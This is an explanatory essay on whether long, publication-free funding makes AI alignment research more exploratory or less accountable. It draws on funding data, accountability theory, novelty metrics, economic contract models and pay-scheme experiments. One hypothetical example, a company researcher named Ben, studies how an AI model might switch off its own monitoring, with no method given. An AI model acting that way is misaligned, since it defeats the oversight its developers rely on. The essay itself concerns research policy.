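# Does Freedom from Publication Pressure Make Alignment Research More Exploratory or Less Accountable?

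## What insulation, exploration and accountability mean here

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Alignment researchers, like other scientists, usually have to publish often to keep a job, a grant or their standing, and this need is called publication pressure. Some avoid it because a donor, an institute or a company pays them for several years and asks for few papers or none. Insulation is funding or employment that lifts this pressure for a set period. People in the field disagree about how it affects the work.

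Supporters of insulation say that researchers who must keep showing results choose projects that are sure to produce them. Nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will work in much more capable systems, so somebody has to try the ones that may fail, which takes years without a deadline. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) calls the constant worry about how one's work will look to others "a severe warping effect" and says a version of it has done huge damage to academic science.

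Critics reply that papers are how outsiders learn what a researcher has done, and that a field finds its mistakes through review by strangers. Without either, a weak idea can last for years among friends who share its premises. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, says that "ideas are not getting the scrutiny they deserve."

Exploration means trying methods or questions whose value is unknown instead of ones whose value is known. Staying with the known ones is exploitation. Accountability means being answerable to someone who can judge the work and act on that judgement. A grant could easily increase exploration and reduce accountability, so both camps could be right. A funder would like to know whether some arrangement can increase exploration without reducing accountability.

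### Where alignment research happens, and who pays

AI companies do a large share of alignment research. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, gives the aim as systems that "consistently follow human intent" and stay controllable and auditable. Anthropic's alignment researchers train its model Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and test whether it stays that way in unusual circumstances. So company alignment work ranges from long-term theory to the behaviour of a product on sale.

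Outside the companies, alignment researchers work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in university groups such as Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, or independently on grants. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago, and its early work started much of the field.

Private donors pay for most of the nonprofit and individual work. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million in 226 grants in 2025, more than all the other donors on the bulletin's list combined, and will give $1 billion in 2026. Smaller grants come from the platform Manifund, which gave $6 million in 234 grants averaging about $26,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them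 to individuals. These sums cover all of AI safety, including policy and misuse prevention, so alignment research alone receives less. A single nonprofit can draw on several of these private donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research group.

Governments also fund some of this work. *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offered up to £1 million per project, though the institute does not expect to run a similar round in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for this fund, which then exceeded £27 million. Much like the supporters, OpenAI argues that independent teams can test assumptions that fit no company's plans, and that their work would still matter if today's dominant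 methods stopped scaling. But the money goes to proposals that have already passed expert review, so OpenAI evidently considers vetting compatible with the "blue-sky ideas" it wants.

Some alignment papers go to the big machine learning conferences, and many appear as preprints on arXiv, a public server that does not require peer review. Much other work appears only on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. OpenAI describes its alignment blog as "a lab notebook" for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. In the discussion under *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, one commenter, apparently from Google DeepMind, says the team there mostly posts its informal work directly to the forums.

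How closely anyone checks the work depends on the venue. *An alignment journal features and policies*, written by the founders of a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, describes conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated, and traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with the problems. On the forums, a few popular pieces get deep scrutiny while most get no expert review. The founders have a journal to promote, but their description is plausible. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, by autumn 2026 the journal was inviting its first papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

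### Three conditions that people run together

People arguing about insulation often conflate having no duty to publish frequently, not disclosing results, and facing no evaluation. A researcher can be in any one of these conditions without the other two.

Ana, a mathematician, has a four-year grant that doesn't require papers. She keeps her notes, including dead ends, on a public web page. After two years she has written no papers, but a panel of outside mathematicians reads her notes, questions her and can stop the funding.

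Ben works at an AI company, where he studies how a model might switch off its own monitoring. His work stays inside the company because it would also serve as instructions for doing so. He is still under pressure, because he must give his manager an internal paper every quarter, another team tries to refute his results, and he would lose his job after two unproductive quarters.

Chloe lives on a stipend that requires her to publish an essay every month. The donor's assistant counts the essays but does not read them. Commenters sometimes point out errors, but nothing happens as a result. She publishes often and hides nothing, but nobody with power over her position judges what she writes.

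Openness alone does not make a researcher accountable, but people tend to treat it as a kind of accountability, so Chloe's case may look wrong. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union's institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, transparency gives a forum the information it needs but does not by itself supply a forum. For a researcher, the forum might be a funder's panel, an employer, a journal's referees or a hiring committee. The consequences can be good ones, such as a renewed grant.

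Under this definition Ben is accountable, but only to colleagues. He lacks external scrutiny, meaning examination by competent people outside both the group that did the work and its funder. Secrecy prevents such scrutiny unless the group lets outsiders in under an agreement. The degree of secrecy varies. For some years MIRI kept results internal unless someone decided to release them, while large companies publish a lot but review it first. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that this review mostly concerned how a paper would look, and that the prospect of a refusal discouraged people from starting some projects. If so, limits on disclosure can reduce exploration as well as scrutiny.

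Bovens also insists that accountability means answering for something already done. This matters for grants that back a person. The proposal *Alignment Fellowship* (2025), which a would-be donor posted on LessWrong, would pay about three people for two years each to work on "whatever they see fit". Nearly all the discussion beneath it concerns how to choose the three, by vote, by nomination or through chains of trust. Coefficient Giving already runs a two-year award, the Century Fellowship, whose fellows need not carry out the plans in their applications. Careful selection may well find good people, but it is a judgement about what they will do. These grants involve accountability in Bovens's sense only if someone later reviews the work, with a renewal or a reputation at stake.

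The three conditions tend to occur together. Writing up research is work, and people who don't have to do it often don't, which leaves a funder with little to evaluate. Much of the critics' case rests on this sequence. Supporters can answer that a short yearly note and a frank conversation would prevent it with little effort. Definitions can't show which side is right, because that depends on how researchers behave when they no longer have to write up their work.

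### How studies measure exploration

Nobody can observe exploration directly, so researchers who study science use novelty measures, which count something in the literature that they expect to accompany it.

One way to measure novelty is to look for new phrases. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) treats a paper as novel if it contains a noun phrase that no earlier paper used and that at least one later paper reuses. However, a new name for an old idea also passes this test. Official keyword lists, such as the expert-maintained vocabulary used to tag biomedical papers, avoid this problem. But *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) warns that this vocabulary is updated slowly, which can make new work look less new than it is.

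A second approach looks at a paper's references, on the theory that creative work joins things that people usually keep apart. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, set out two versions. For the first, take every pair of journals $i$ and $j$ in a paper's reference list and compute

$$\text{commonness}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}\,N}{N_i\,N_j}$$

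where $N_{ij}$ is the number of times that year's papers cite the two journals together, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of cited pairs that include each journal, and $N$ is the number of all pairs. Suppose a year has a million pairs, one journal appears in 10,000 of them, another in 2,000, and the two meet only twice. Commonness is then 2 × 1,000,000 / (10,000 × 2,000), or 0.1, a rare match. The paper's score comes from the unusual end of its list: the tenth percentile of all its commonness values, turned into a negative logarithm so that rarer means higher. If that percentile is 0.1, the score is about 2.3.

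The other version counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and that a later paper cites together again within three years. A new pair adds more to the score when there is less overlap between the journals that each is usually cited with.

Bornmann and colleagues checked both scores against experts who had tagged biomedical papers with labels such as "new finding". A rise of one standard deviation in the first score was associated with 7.47% more "new finding" tags. The second score mostly did not match the experts' tags. An effect of that size can show up across thousands of papers, but it would not help in judging one grantee. The paper also cites interviews in which researchers traced their landmark ideas to practical problems and talks with colleagues, and said they afterwards used the references to place the idea in its field.

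The formula doesn't work on an alignment forum post that cites only other forum posts, because the post contains no pairs of journals. Checking whether a phrase is reused or a pair is repeated also takes some years, which is a long time in a field this young.

Asking experts to rate a paper's novelty may not separate novelty from general quality. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) examined novelty ratings by reviewers at a large machine learning conference, using the papers that reviewers agreed were most or least novel. Sorting these papers by technical novelty was almost the same as sorting them into accepted and rejected, with a match of 93.5%. One automated system seemed to predict the novelty ratings well (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation vanished among accepted papers alone, because the system had been picking up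 general quality. None of the ten systems they tested on AI papers did well throughout.

Some studies track researchers instead of papers and measure exploration by whether a researcher changes topic, comparing the subjects or references of earlier and later work. This suits questions about careers, but it counts researchers as explorers even if they moved into a fashionable area because funders like it. It also misses researchers who spend ten years on the same hard question and try a new method every year.

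### How studies measure quality

Citations are the usual proxy for quality, and many studies look only at hit papers, those among the most cited few percent of their field and year. But citations measure attention, which depends on fashion and fame as well as merit. This is a bigger problem in a small field, where a single friendly group can decide which papers become hits. If a specialty produces a hundred papers in a year, its top 5% is only five papers. Citation databases also leave out most forum posts, so people use other measures. A commenter under *Alignment Fellowship*, for example, defends a $12,000 grant by noting that the recipient's discovery was for a while the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum. The votes are some evidence of quality, but they come from the community whose judgement the critics doubt.

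Expert grading avoids the counting problem if the experts agree on what is good, but alignment experts don't. The Alignment Journal's editors intend to reject without review any benchmark papers and reports of what someone found inside a model, unless they include a formal claim. Machine learning conferences publish many of both. A panel drawn from one group could give low grades to most of the work the other values.

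Of these measures, replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result holds, is the least affected by how appealing the work seems. But it requires access to the model, which outsiders may lack, and a conceptual argument gives them nothing to rerun. A result can also replicate in today's systems and have no bearing on later ones. No one can yet run the most important test, which is whether a method keeps a far more capable system to its intended goals. OpenAI acknowledges that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

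### What kinds of evidence exist

The cleanest test of insulation would randomly assign half of a few hundred alignment researchers to five years of funding with no duty to publish, and the other half to ordinary short grants. Ten years later, judges who did not know which funding each researcher had received would grade the work. None of the evidence comes from such a trial. The field is small, funders pick people they already believe in, and the judges would disagree about the grades.

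The available evidence is indirect. Economists use models to work out exactly what a researcher would choose to do under a given reward, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions. Experiments assign people to conditions at random, but often use artificial tasks that last about an hour. Comparisons of funding programmes involve real scientists and real money, but it is always possible that the flexible funding went to people who would have done unusual work anyway. With career data, researchers can compare the same person before and after tenure, though that person has also become older and more senior. All of this evidence comes from other sciences, where journals, citations and tests of success are better established than in alignment.

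The record of alignment research covers the relevant researchers but has no comparison group. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which assembles 323 events across 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, reports that money and research attention rarely move together and that one tends to trail the other by years. A timeline like that can show which came first, but not what the same researchers would have done with less freedom.

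## What economic models of research incentives predict

A researcher who has nothing to show after two years may have tried something hard that failed, or may have done very little, and her funder often can't tell which. This is the problem of hidden effort, in which a funder sees results but not how hard or how well the researcher worked. Economists study it with models in which one party sets the terms of pay and another, knowing those terms, decides how to work.

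Early economic models of incentives dealt with jobs like fitting windshields, where more effort means more output and paying for output works well. *Incentives for Innovation*, a literature survey by Ederer and Manso, describes two reasons to doubt that this carries over to research. Luck plays a larger part in innovative work, so a funder who pays for results is partly paying for luck. And if the funder can measure only some of what matters, a researcher paid by that measure will neglect the rest, so a fixed wage may do better. Both are reasons not to pay researchers per paper. But these older models leave out learning from trying things, which is why people explore.

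### A known method and a new one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) builds its model around that learning. A researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period she can use a method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance nobody knows, or shirk. Shirking takes no effort but succeeds less often than either method. The new method initially seems less likely to succeed than the known one, but if she tries it and succeeds, it then seems more likely to.

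Suppose a researcher's known method succeeds 50% of the time, while a new method has a 40% chance of success at first and a 90% chance after one success. The figures for the new method follow if there is a 4/9 chance that it succeeds 90% of the time and a 5/9 chance that it never succeeds. If the new method fails, she returns to the known one.

Using the known method twice gives 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.00 expected successes. A researcher who explores expects only 0.4 in the first period. In the second, she has a 0.4 chance of holding a method that works nine times in ten, and a 0.6 chance of being back at 0.5:

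$$0.4 + (0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 0.4 + 0.66 = 1.06$$

Exploring is slightly better overall, though it looks worse for the whole of the first period. More generally, call the known method's chance $p$, the new method's starting chance $q$, and its chance after one success $q_S$. Manso's condition for exploring to pay then comes to

$$q \geq \frac{p}{1 + q_S - p}$$

which is 0.5/1.4 here, or about 0.36. So a method can start well behind the known one and still be worth a try.

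Manso adds that a researcher with more periods ahead of her should accept fewer successes at the start, since she can use what she learns for longer. With five periods instead of two, the same numbers give 0.4 + 4 × 0.66 = 3.04 successes from exploring, against 2.50 without it. The advantage of exploring grows from 6% to 22%. This is the simplest form of the supporters' argument for long grants.

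What the researcher actually does depends on which results the funder rewards.

| The funder rewards success in | Known method twice | New method first | The researcher's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| period one only | 0.50 | 0.40 | known method |
| period two only | 0.50 | 0.66 | new method |
| both periods equally | 1.00 | 1.06 | new method, by a small margin |
| neither period | 0 | 0 | shirk |

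The last row shows what critics worry about. A funder who never judges anything removes the researcher's reason to play safe, but also her reason to work. Judging only the second period discourages both playing safe and idling, but only if the reward is large. The researcher could idle in period one and use the known method in period two, with a 0.5 chance of the reward. Exploring first raises that chance by just 0.16, so she gains from exploring only if the reward is worth more than six times the effort of one period.

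### The contract that makes her explore

Manso then looked for the cheapest pay scheme under which the researcher would choose to explore. He assumed that the funder can't fine her, so pay never falls below zero. To apply his result to the example, suppose that shirking succeeds a quarter of the time, as in Manso's illustrations, and that both methods take the same effort. Measured in units of one period's effort, the funder then pays about 5.5 for two successes, 4 for a failure followed by a success, and nothing for two failures or a success followed by a failure.

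A researcher who fails and recovers therefore earns more than one who succeeds early and then fails. The funder pays nothing for an early success alone, because the known method produces early successes more often and paying for them would draw her towards it. Two successes in a row are better evidence that she explored. The 4 units for recovering from an early failure give her a reason to keep working and make her less afraid of failing early. A flat 4 units for every success would also get her to explore, but would cost the funder about a third more.

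The case for tolerating early failure is much broader than the case for rewarding it, although economists often summarise the result as "tolerate, or even reward, early failure". In this example the funder tolerates failure without paying for it. Manso's contract pays for failure only when an early failure is stronger evidence of exploring than two successes are. His own illustrative numbers, in which the new method's chance of success starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 after a success, meet that condition. If both methods take equal effort, the researcher then gets about 0.67 for failing in period one. But exploring yields only 0.86 expected successes, against 1.00 for the established method, so a funder would want it only if the knowledge had some value beyond the two periods.

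The funder also has to commit to the terms in advance. A researcher whose new method has just worked needs only a small bonus to carry on with it, so a funder who could reset her pay each period would give her little for the discovery. The funder could then motivate her only through pay for the first period's result, but a bonus for success would lead her to use the known method, and she could earn a bonus for failure by doing no work. With the numbers above, no series of one-period contracts gets her to explore. A yearly grant that the funder renews on the strength of last year's results is close to such a series. In Manso's model, then, a generous short grant cannot replace a long commitment.

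Job security has a less certain effect. Threatening to remove the researcher after an early failure discourages her from idling, but it also pushes her towards the known method. Manso finds that the threat helps if she is mainly tempted to idle and hurts if she is mainly tempted to play safe. Supporters and critics of insulation disagree about much the same thing, since supporters picture a researcher who would play safe and critics picture one who would drift. In the worked example the researcher is tempted to idle, so a funder who ends the grant after an early failure can cut the pay for two successes from 5.5 to about 4.9 and still get her to explore. The funder then loses whatever she would have done with the known method in period two.

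She must also find out whether the first period went well, or she can't decide whether to switch. Without that information, she can use the new method in both periods, which gives 0.8 expected successes, or try it once and then return to the known method, which gives 0.9. Both are worse than never exploring. In some kinds of research she can see for herself whether an idea worked, but in others she needs a competent outsider to tell her, and if nobody questions her work she may carry on with a failed method for years. Manso's model attaches no penalty to this feedback, so it predicts that she will explore better if a funder gives her plenty of criticism without making her next salary depend on it.

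There is some evidence beyond the mathematics. Ederer and Manso report that in a laboratory experiment, people explored more when paid this way, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists on broadly similar terms.

Manso assumes that the funder knows how able the researcher is, but funders usually have to guess. Halac et al. (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, found that when ability and effort are both hidden, the terms that suit the funder best typically make a less able researcher stop experimenting too early. This problem disappears if only one of the two is hidden. *Rewarding failure* (2024) describes a similar setting in which experiments lead to production. The funder has to reward success because effort is hidden, but when ability is also hidden, it can be worth rewarding failure during the experiments too. The funder uses the length of the experiments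 and the timing of payments to sort stronger researchers from weaker ones, so the terms of a grant can help select stronger researchers.

### Why hidden effort favours safe projects

Most researchers' careers depend on their standing among other researchers, and no single funder decides how that standing is earned. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model the scientific community itself as the funder. In their model, the public gives the community jobs, money and prestige in proportion to what it discovers, and the community divides these among its members by whichever custom they like best.

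In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each researcher does one project and chooses how hard to work and how much risk to take. Researchers dislike effort and uncertain income, but are indifferent to risk itself. A riskier project is less likely to produce a publishable result, but any such result is worth more on average. Output is highest at an intermediate level of risk. The model also assumes that all researchers are alike, and that the community sees the value of what they publish but not their effort or the risk they took.

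If the community could see effort, it would pay everyone who worked as agreed the same amount, whatever their results. Researchers would then have no reason to fear failure and would take the amount of risk that produces the most science. This holds even if the community can't see how much risk they take, so in this model the problem comes from hidden effort.

When a research community can't observe effort, equal pay gives its members no reason to work, so it has to pay more to those who publish. But an unpublishable result is good evidence that a researcher took a risk and only weak evidence that she worked hard. Paying more for publication therefore penalises risk-taking. The community could offset this with very large rewards for major discoveries, but these would make incomes more uncertain, which members don't want. They settle for a flatter pay scale and safer projects. *Risky Business*,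 an FQxI article on caution in science, says that even forgiving peers prefer an actual paper to "a story of how they took a risk".

Gross and Bergstrom work through a numerical case. Let effort $e$ and risk $r$ both run from 0 to 1, let the chance of publishing be $e(1-r)$, and let the average value of a published result be $r$. Expected output is then

$$e\,r\,(1-r)$$

Expected output peaks at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of 0.5. Under the rewards that researchers prefer, it is about 0.203, or 19% lower, partly because they work less hard. A hypothetical planner who cared above all about discovery could get the full 0.25 with steeper rewards, but the researchers would be worse off. They would accept some loss of output because taking less risk leaves them with nothing to show less often. At full effort, lowering the risk from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts a researcher's chance of having nothing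 from 50% to 30%, while her expected output only falls to 0.21.

The 19% depends on the formulas chosen for the example, so only the direction of the effect deserves much weight. Gross and Bergstrom proved that direction for the case in which effort affects only the chance of publishing. For the case in which effort also improves the published result, they have a second example with the same direction but no general proof. The model also simplifies heavily by giving each researcher a single project. Real researchers can keep a safe project going beside a risky one, and some can get a useful paper out of a failed one.

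Stephen Curry of the Research on Research Institute raises a more basic doubt. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, he isn't sure that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries, though he says he hasn't looked closely at the evidence. Gross and Bergstrom assume that riskier work is worth more when it succeeds. If that were wrong, science would lose little from caution or from publication pressure.

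If Gross and Bergstrom's model is right, a grant that asks for no papers removes the penalty on risk that comes with rewarding publication, but it also removes the incentive to work that the reward supplied. Someone who can see researchers' effort could reward it directly. Gross and Bergstrom agree that bosses and colleagues usually can see it, but they argue that university bosses reward people according to the wider community's opinion. A small institute might instead have a director who follows the work from week to week, pays everyone a steady salary and forgives honest failures, which is close to the model's solution for visible effort. This would not work for a donor who sends money abroad and hears nothing for three years. Because the director is an insider, the arrangement provides accountability without external scrutiny.

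Insulation from publication pressure is also temporary. A researcher on a four-year grant will probably apply for another, and Gross and Bergstrom point out that even programmes for risky research ask applicants what their earlier grants produced, so she may start to feel the pressure again in year three.

### Researchers who leave the exploring to others

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) used computer simulations to challenge the idea that science does best when good people are chosen and left alone, a simpler proposal that some supporters of insulation make. Their "scientific state of nature" is a community with no institutional control over what its members study.

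*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains simulations of this kind with the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug's success rate is known, and the new drug may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, sees how her patients do, hears from some colleagues and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. If the new drug is better but by chance does badly at first, every doctor may stop prescribing it, and then no further evidence arrives to correct them. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes a real case in which an influential but flawed 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Decades passed before Warren and Marshall showed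 that bacteria cause ulcers.

A community avoids this trap more often if some members keep testing options they think are worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman studied this behaviour. In Wu and O'Connor's summary, such testing helps the group, but individual scientists have too little reason to do it because each can wait and learn from someone else's tests. Cripps, Keller and Rady derived a similar result mathematically in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, finding too little experimentation in every equilibrium where players base their choices only on their current beliefs.

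Suppose the new method in the earlier example starts at 0.3 instead of 0.4, with everything else the same. A researcher who tries it gives up 0.2 expected successes in period one and gains 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, in period two, so she would not try it for her own benefit alone. Now suppose that ten researchers all learn the result of the trial. Each gains 0.12 in period two, for a total of 1.2, which is six times the loss in period one. The group would be much better off if one member tried the method, but whoever tried it would still lose more than she gained.

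Freedom from publication pressure does not by itself lead researchers to try different approaches. A researcher with a long grant and no duties may well pursue whatever she already finds most promising, and if her colleagues share her opinions, they will all pursue the same approaches. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that in some situations science would do better if someone actively encouraged "unpopular, risky science". A funder who followed this advice would look for neglected approaches and pay people to try them. That involves more direction than most supporters of insulating researchers from publication pressure have in mind.

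The argument also depends on openness. If the researcher who tries the method tells nobody, the other nine gain nothing. A short note is enough, but it has to report failures too, or someone else will repeat them. Wu and O'Connor describe a related simulation by Wu in which a small group reads everyone else's results and shares none of its own. That group reaches the truth more often than it did when it shared. Everyone else has less evidence and so spends longer on poor options. Secrecy can therefore prolong exploration in a field, but in this simulation only the secretive group benefits from it.

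Earlier simulations by Zollman favoured small, secluded groups under some conditions. Communities whose members communicated less were slower to agree but more likely to be right, because a misleading result didn't reach everyone at once. Rosenstock and colleagues reran these simulations with a wider range of settings and found that seclusion helped only where learning was very hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and methods that were almost equally good (Zollman had set their success rates at 0.5 and 0.501). Elsewhere it only slowed agreement. They found that the results of Kummerfeld and Zollman's comparison of networks were also sensitive to the settings. The free-riding argument is separate, but free-riding probably also does less harm where the better method is easy to spot. Alignment research has few people and little decisive evidence, so it might fall within the narrow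 range where seclusion helps, but nobody knows how close its rival methods are in quality.

### If nobody can recognise late success

Manso's contract works because the researcher and the funder can both see whether period two succeeded. He concedes that for many employees no verifiable measure of long-term performance exists, and that a company must then rely on its reputation for tolerating failure. Suppose that in the worked example the funder judges period two correctly three times in four. The explorer's chance of a favourable verdict falls from 0.66 to 0.58, while someone who sticks to the known method stays at 0.5. Exploring now improves her chances by 0.08 instead of 0.16, so the funder has to double the reward to motivate her equally. If the verdict is no better than a coin toss, her incentives are the same as if nobody judged her work.

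Bias in how a funder judges results may be worse than random error. If a funder always recognises success with the known method but misses more than about 44% of the new method's successes because they look unfamiliar, the researcher does better with the known method even if only late results count. A long grant can therefore still produce conventional work if the funder has conventional tastes.

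Gross and Bergstrom likewise assume that the community can tell how valuable a published result is. Their remedy for excessive caution, larger rewards for larger discoveries, depends on this assumption. If the community could only count papers, every researcher would choose the project most certain to yield one. In their numerical example, researchers would then take no risk and publish papers with no value. Gross and Bergstrom also doubt that an outside planner could judge the value of discoveries, because doing so takes close knowledge of the field. A planner would have to ask the researchers and would become "no more than a conduit for the investigators' collective judgements".

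Kummerfeld and Zollman's argument depends less on the funder, who only has to notice which approaches people are neglecting, and more on researchers being able to tell whether a trial worked. Researchers in the simulations always can. For researchers who can't, further trials take up time without bringing anyone closer to the truth.

Alignment funders are close to the case in which all this fails, because the most important test involves systems that don't exist yet. But they can still look at the work itself. Manso finds that when a funder has an imperfect signal of what the researcher did, the best contract uses both that signal and the results, and gives the signal more weight as it becomes more reliable. Ana, the mathematician whose outside panel reads her notes, gives her funder this kind of signal. The panel can't know whether her approach will succeed, but by asking about her dead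 ends it can find out whether she tried anything hard and whether she had a good reason for giving it up.

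## Experiments on pay schemes, grant length and the judging of novel proposals

Manso's model predicts that people explore when they are not penalized for early failure and are rewarded for later success. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this on 379 volunteers, who ran a simulated lemonade stand for about an hour at a Harvard Business School laboratory.

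### Paying for results late, early or never

Each player ran the stand for 20 rounds. In every round she chose a site, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw her profit and one hint from her customers. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling sour, expensive, green lemonade in the business district, and mentioned that he had never tried another site. His advice was sound, but the most profitable stand sold sweet, cheap, pink lemonade by the school. A player who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices before she earned as much as she would have with the manager's recipe, so moving could easily look like a mistake at first.

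Ederer and Manso randomly assigned players to pay schemes. Some got a flat wage, which resembles a grant that nobody ever reviews. Some got half the profits from all 20 rounds, which is closer to steady publication pressure. Others got half the profits from the last ten rounds only, which is closer to a long grant with one serious review at the end. Two further groups were paid the same way as this last group but could lose the stand halfway through.

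| Pay scheme | Players | Choices of a site outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| half of late profits | 47 | 82% | about 80% |
| half of late profits, with possible dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| half of late profits, with possible dismissal and severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% |

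(In the two dismissal groups, the last column covers only players who kept their stands.)

Players paid for late profits did best, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. Their stands also made the most money over the whole game, at 111 francs (the game's currency) a round, compared with 102 under the flat wage and 96 under the full profit share.

The flat wage matters most for the dispute over insulation, because it removed every penalty for failing. In the first ten rounds, players on the flat wage tried other sites only slightly more often than players paid for profits in every round, and the gap could be due to chance. They took about 24 seconds over each decision, compared with 30 or 31 for the others, and only 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of players paid for late profits. Many said afterwards that they had tried to finish the game with as little effort as possible.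 They were also still varying their recipes late in the game, when players paid for late profits had mostly settled on the best option they had found. This behavior is fairly close to what critics fear from a grant without any evaluation.

But the average combines two groups, because people on a flat wage tended to fill in either the whole record sheet or none of it. Of those who put in more effort, 65% ended at the school, compared with 47% of the rest, though with so few players that difference may also be due to chance. A supporter of insulation could reply that a funder should pick people who put in more effort.

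The late-pay scheme did not depend on selecting particular people. Its players earned nothing from the first ten rounds and could have idled through them, but the prospect of a later reward was enough to keep them working. In those rounds they took more time and kept better records than the flat-wage group.

The threat of dismissal undid most of this. In the dismissal groups, the game ended after ten rounds for anyone whose total profits by then were below 800 francs. Players could earn that much by following the old manager's advice. Players without severance pay tried other sites about as rarely as people paid for every round, and only 45% of those who weren't dismissed ended at the school. A long grant with an early renewal decision based on results would put a researcher in a similar position.

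Severance pay of 250 francs seemed to reduce the harm from the threat of dismissal. It raised early exploration from 47% to 59%, a difference just large enough to be unlikely by chance. Among players who were not dismissed, more of those offered severance pay ended at the school, but when all players, including those dismissed, are compared at round ten, that advantage could be chance. The benefit of severance pay is therefore less certain than the harm from the threat, which is well supported.

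Ederer and Manso measured each player's risk aversion separately and found that pressure affected the more risk-averse players most. These players explored less than others when pay depended on every round or when they could be dismissed. When pay depended only on later rounds and players could not be dismissed, risk aversion made no clear difference.

A pay scheme might also work as a hint, since someone who is paid nothing for the first ten rounds may guess that the experimenter wants her to explore. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 players both profit-sharing schemes and rolled a die to decide which applied. Players were still more likely to end at the school under the late share (69%) than under the other scheme (39%).

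### When exploring is a bad bet

A smaller experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles copied Manso's model almost exactly. In each of two periods, 30 people chose between staying at home for free, prospecting on a mountain with a 50% chance of gold, and prospecting on an unknown mountain that either always had gold or never did. They paid a small fee to prospect, which represented effort. Everyone played under all three pay schemes.

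When the unknown mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 players tried it first if they were paid only for the second period, and nine did if they were paid for both periods. On a flat wage, 25 stayed at home. Ederer and Manso calculate that the players' plans gave them a 60% chance of finding gold in the second period when they were paid only for that period, 53% when they were paid for both, and 8% on a flat wage.

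The flat wage did far more harm in the prospecting task than at the lemonade stand. One likely reason is that some people enjoyed running the stand as a puzzle, while prospecting was only a fee to pay or avoid. How badly people drift without evaluation therefore seems to depend on how much they care about the task. Alignment researchers presumably care a good deal, so they would be closer to the lemonade players who filled in every row.

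In the prospecting game, late pay raised the funder's expected profit slightly when the unknown mountain was promising, but lowered it much more when the mountain was very unlikely to be rich. With a 35% chance that the mountain was rich, expected profit was 91 nuggets under late pay and 87 when both periods paid. With a 5% chance, the figures were 59 and 76, because more than half the players under late pay sat out the first period. The case for late pay therefore depends on how good the untried ideas are, which a research funder seldom knows.

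Both games leave out most of what makes research hard to fund. Participants earned an average of $24 to $33, and the games involved no colleagues or careers. The most important omission is argument over whether a late success is real, which is much of the difficulty in alignment research. The games avoided it because the computer reported the exact result each time.

The lemonade result also rests on groups of about 50 people. In *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, researchers in Shanghai and Singapore repeat the three main pay schemes. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date in April 2026.

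### What professors would do with a longer grant

Unlike the lemonade players, who had only one paymaster, researchers with long grants usually also have an employer, a reputation and other funders to think about. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at about 150 American universities what they would do with an unexpected grant. They emailed 131,672 people, and 3.33% completed the survey. They kept the responses of the 4,175 who were professors doing research, in fields from history to medicine.

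Myers and Tham set the grant's size at random between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the money would allow. Of the professors, 61% chose enlarging current projects, 53% riskier projects, 36% faster work, 33% projects less related to current work and 17% greater accuracy.

Myers and Tham estimate that doubling a grant's length cuts the share of professors who choose faster work by about four percentage points. Longer grants had no clear effect on whether professors overall chose riskier projects. Only tenured professors became more willing to take risks, and the effect of doubling the length was about seven percentage points higher for them than for untenured professors.

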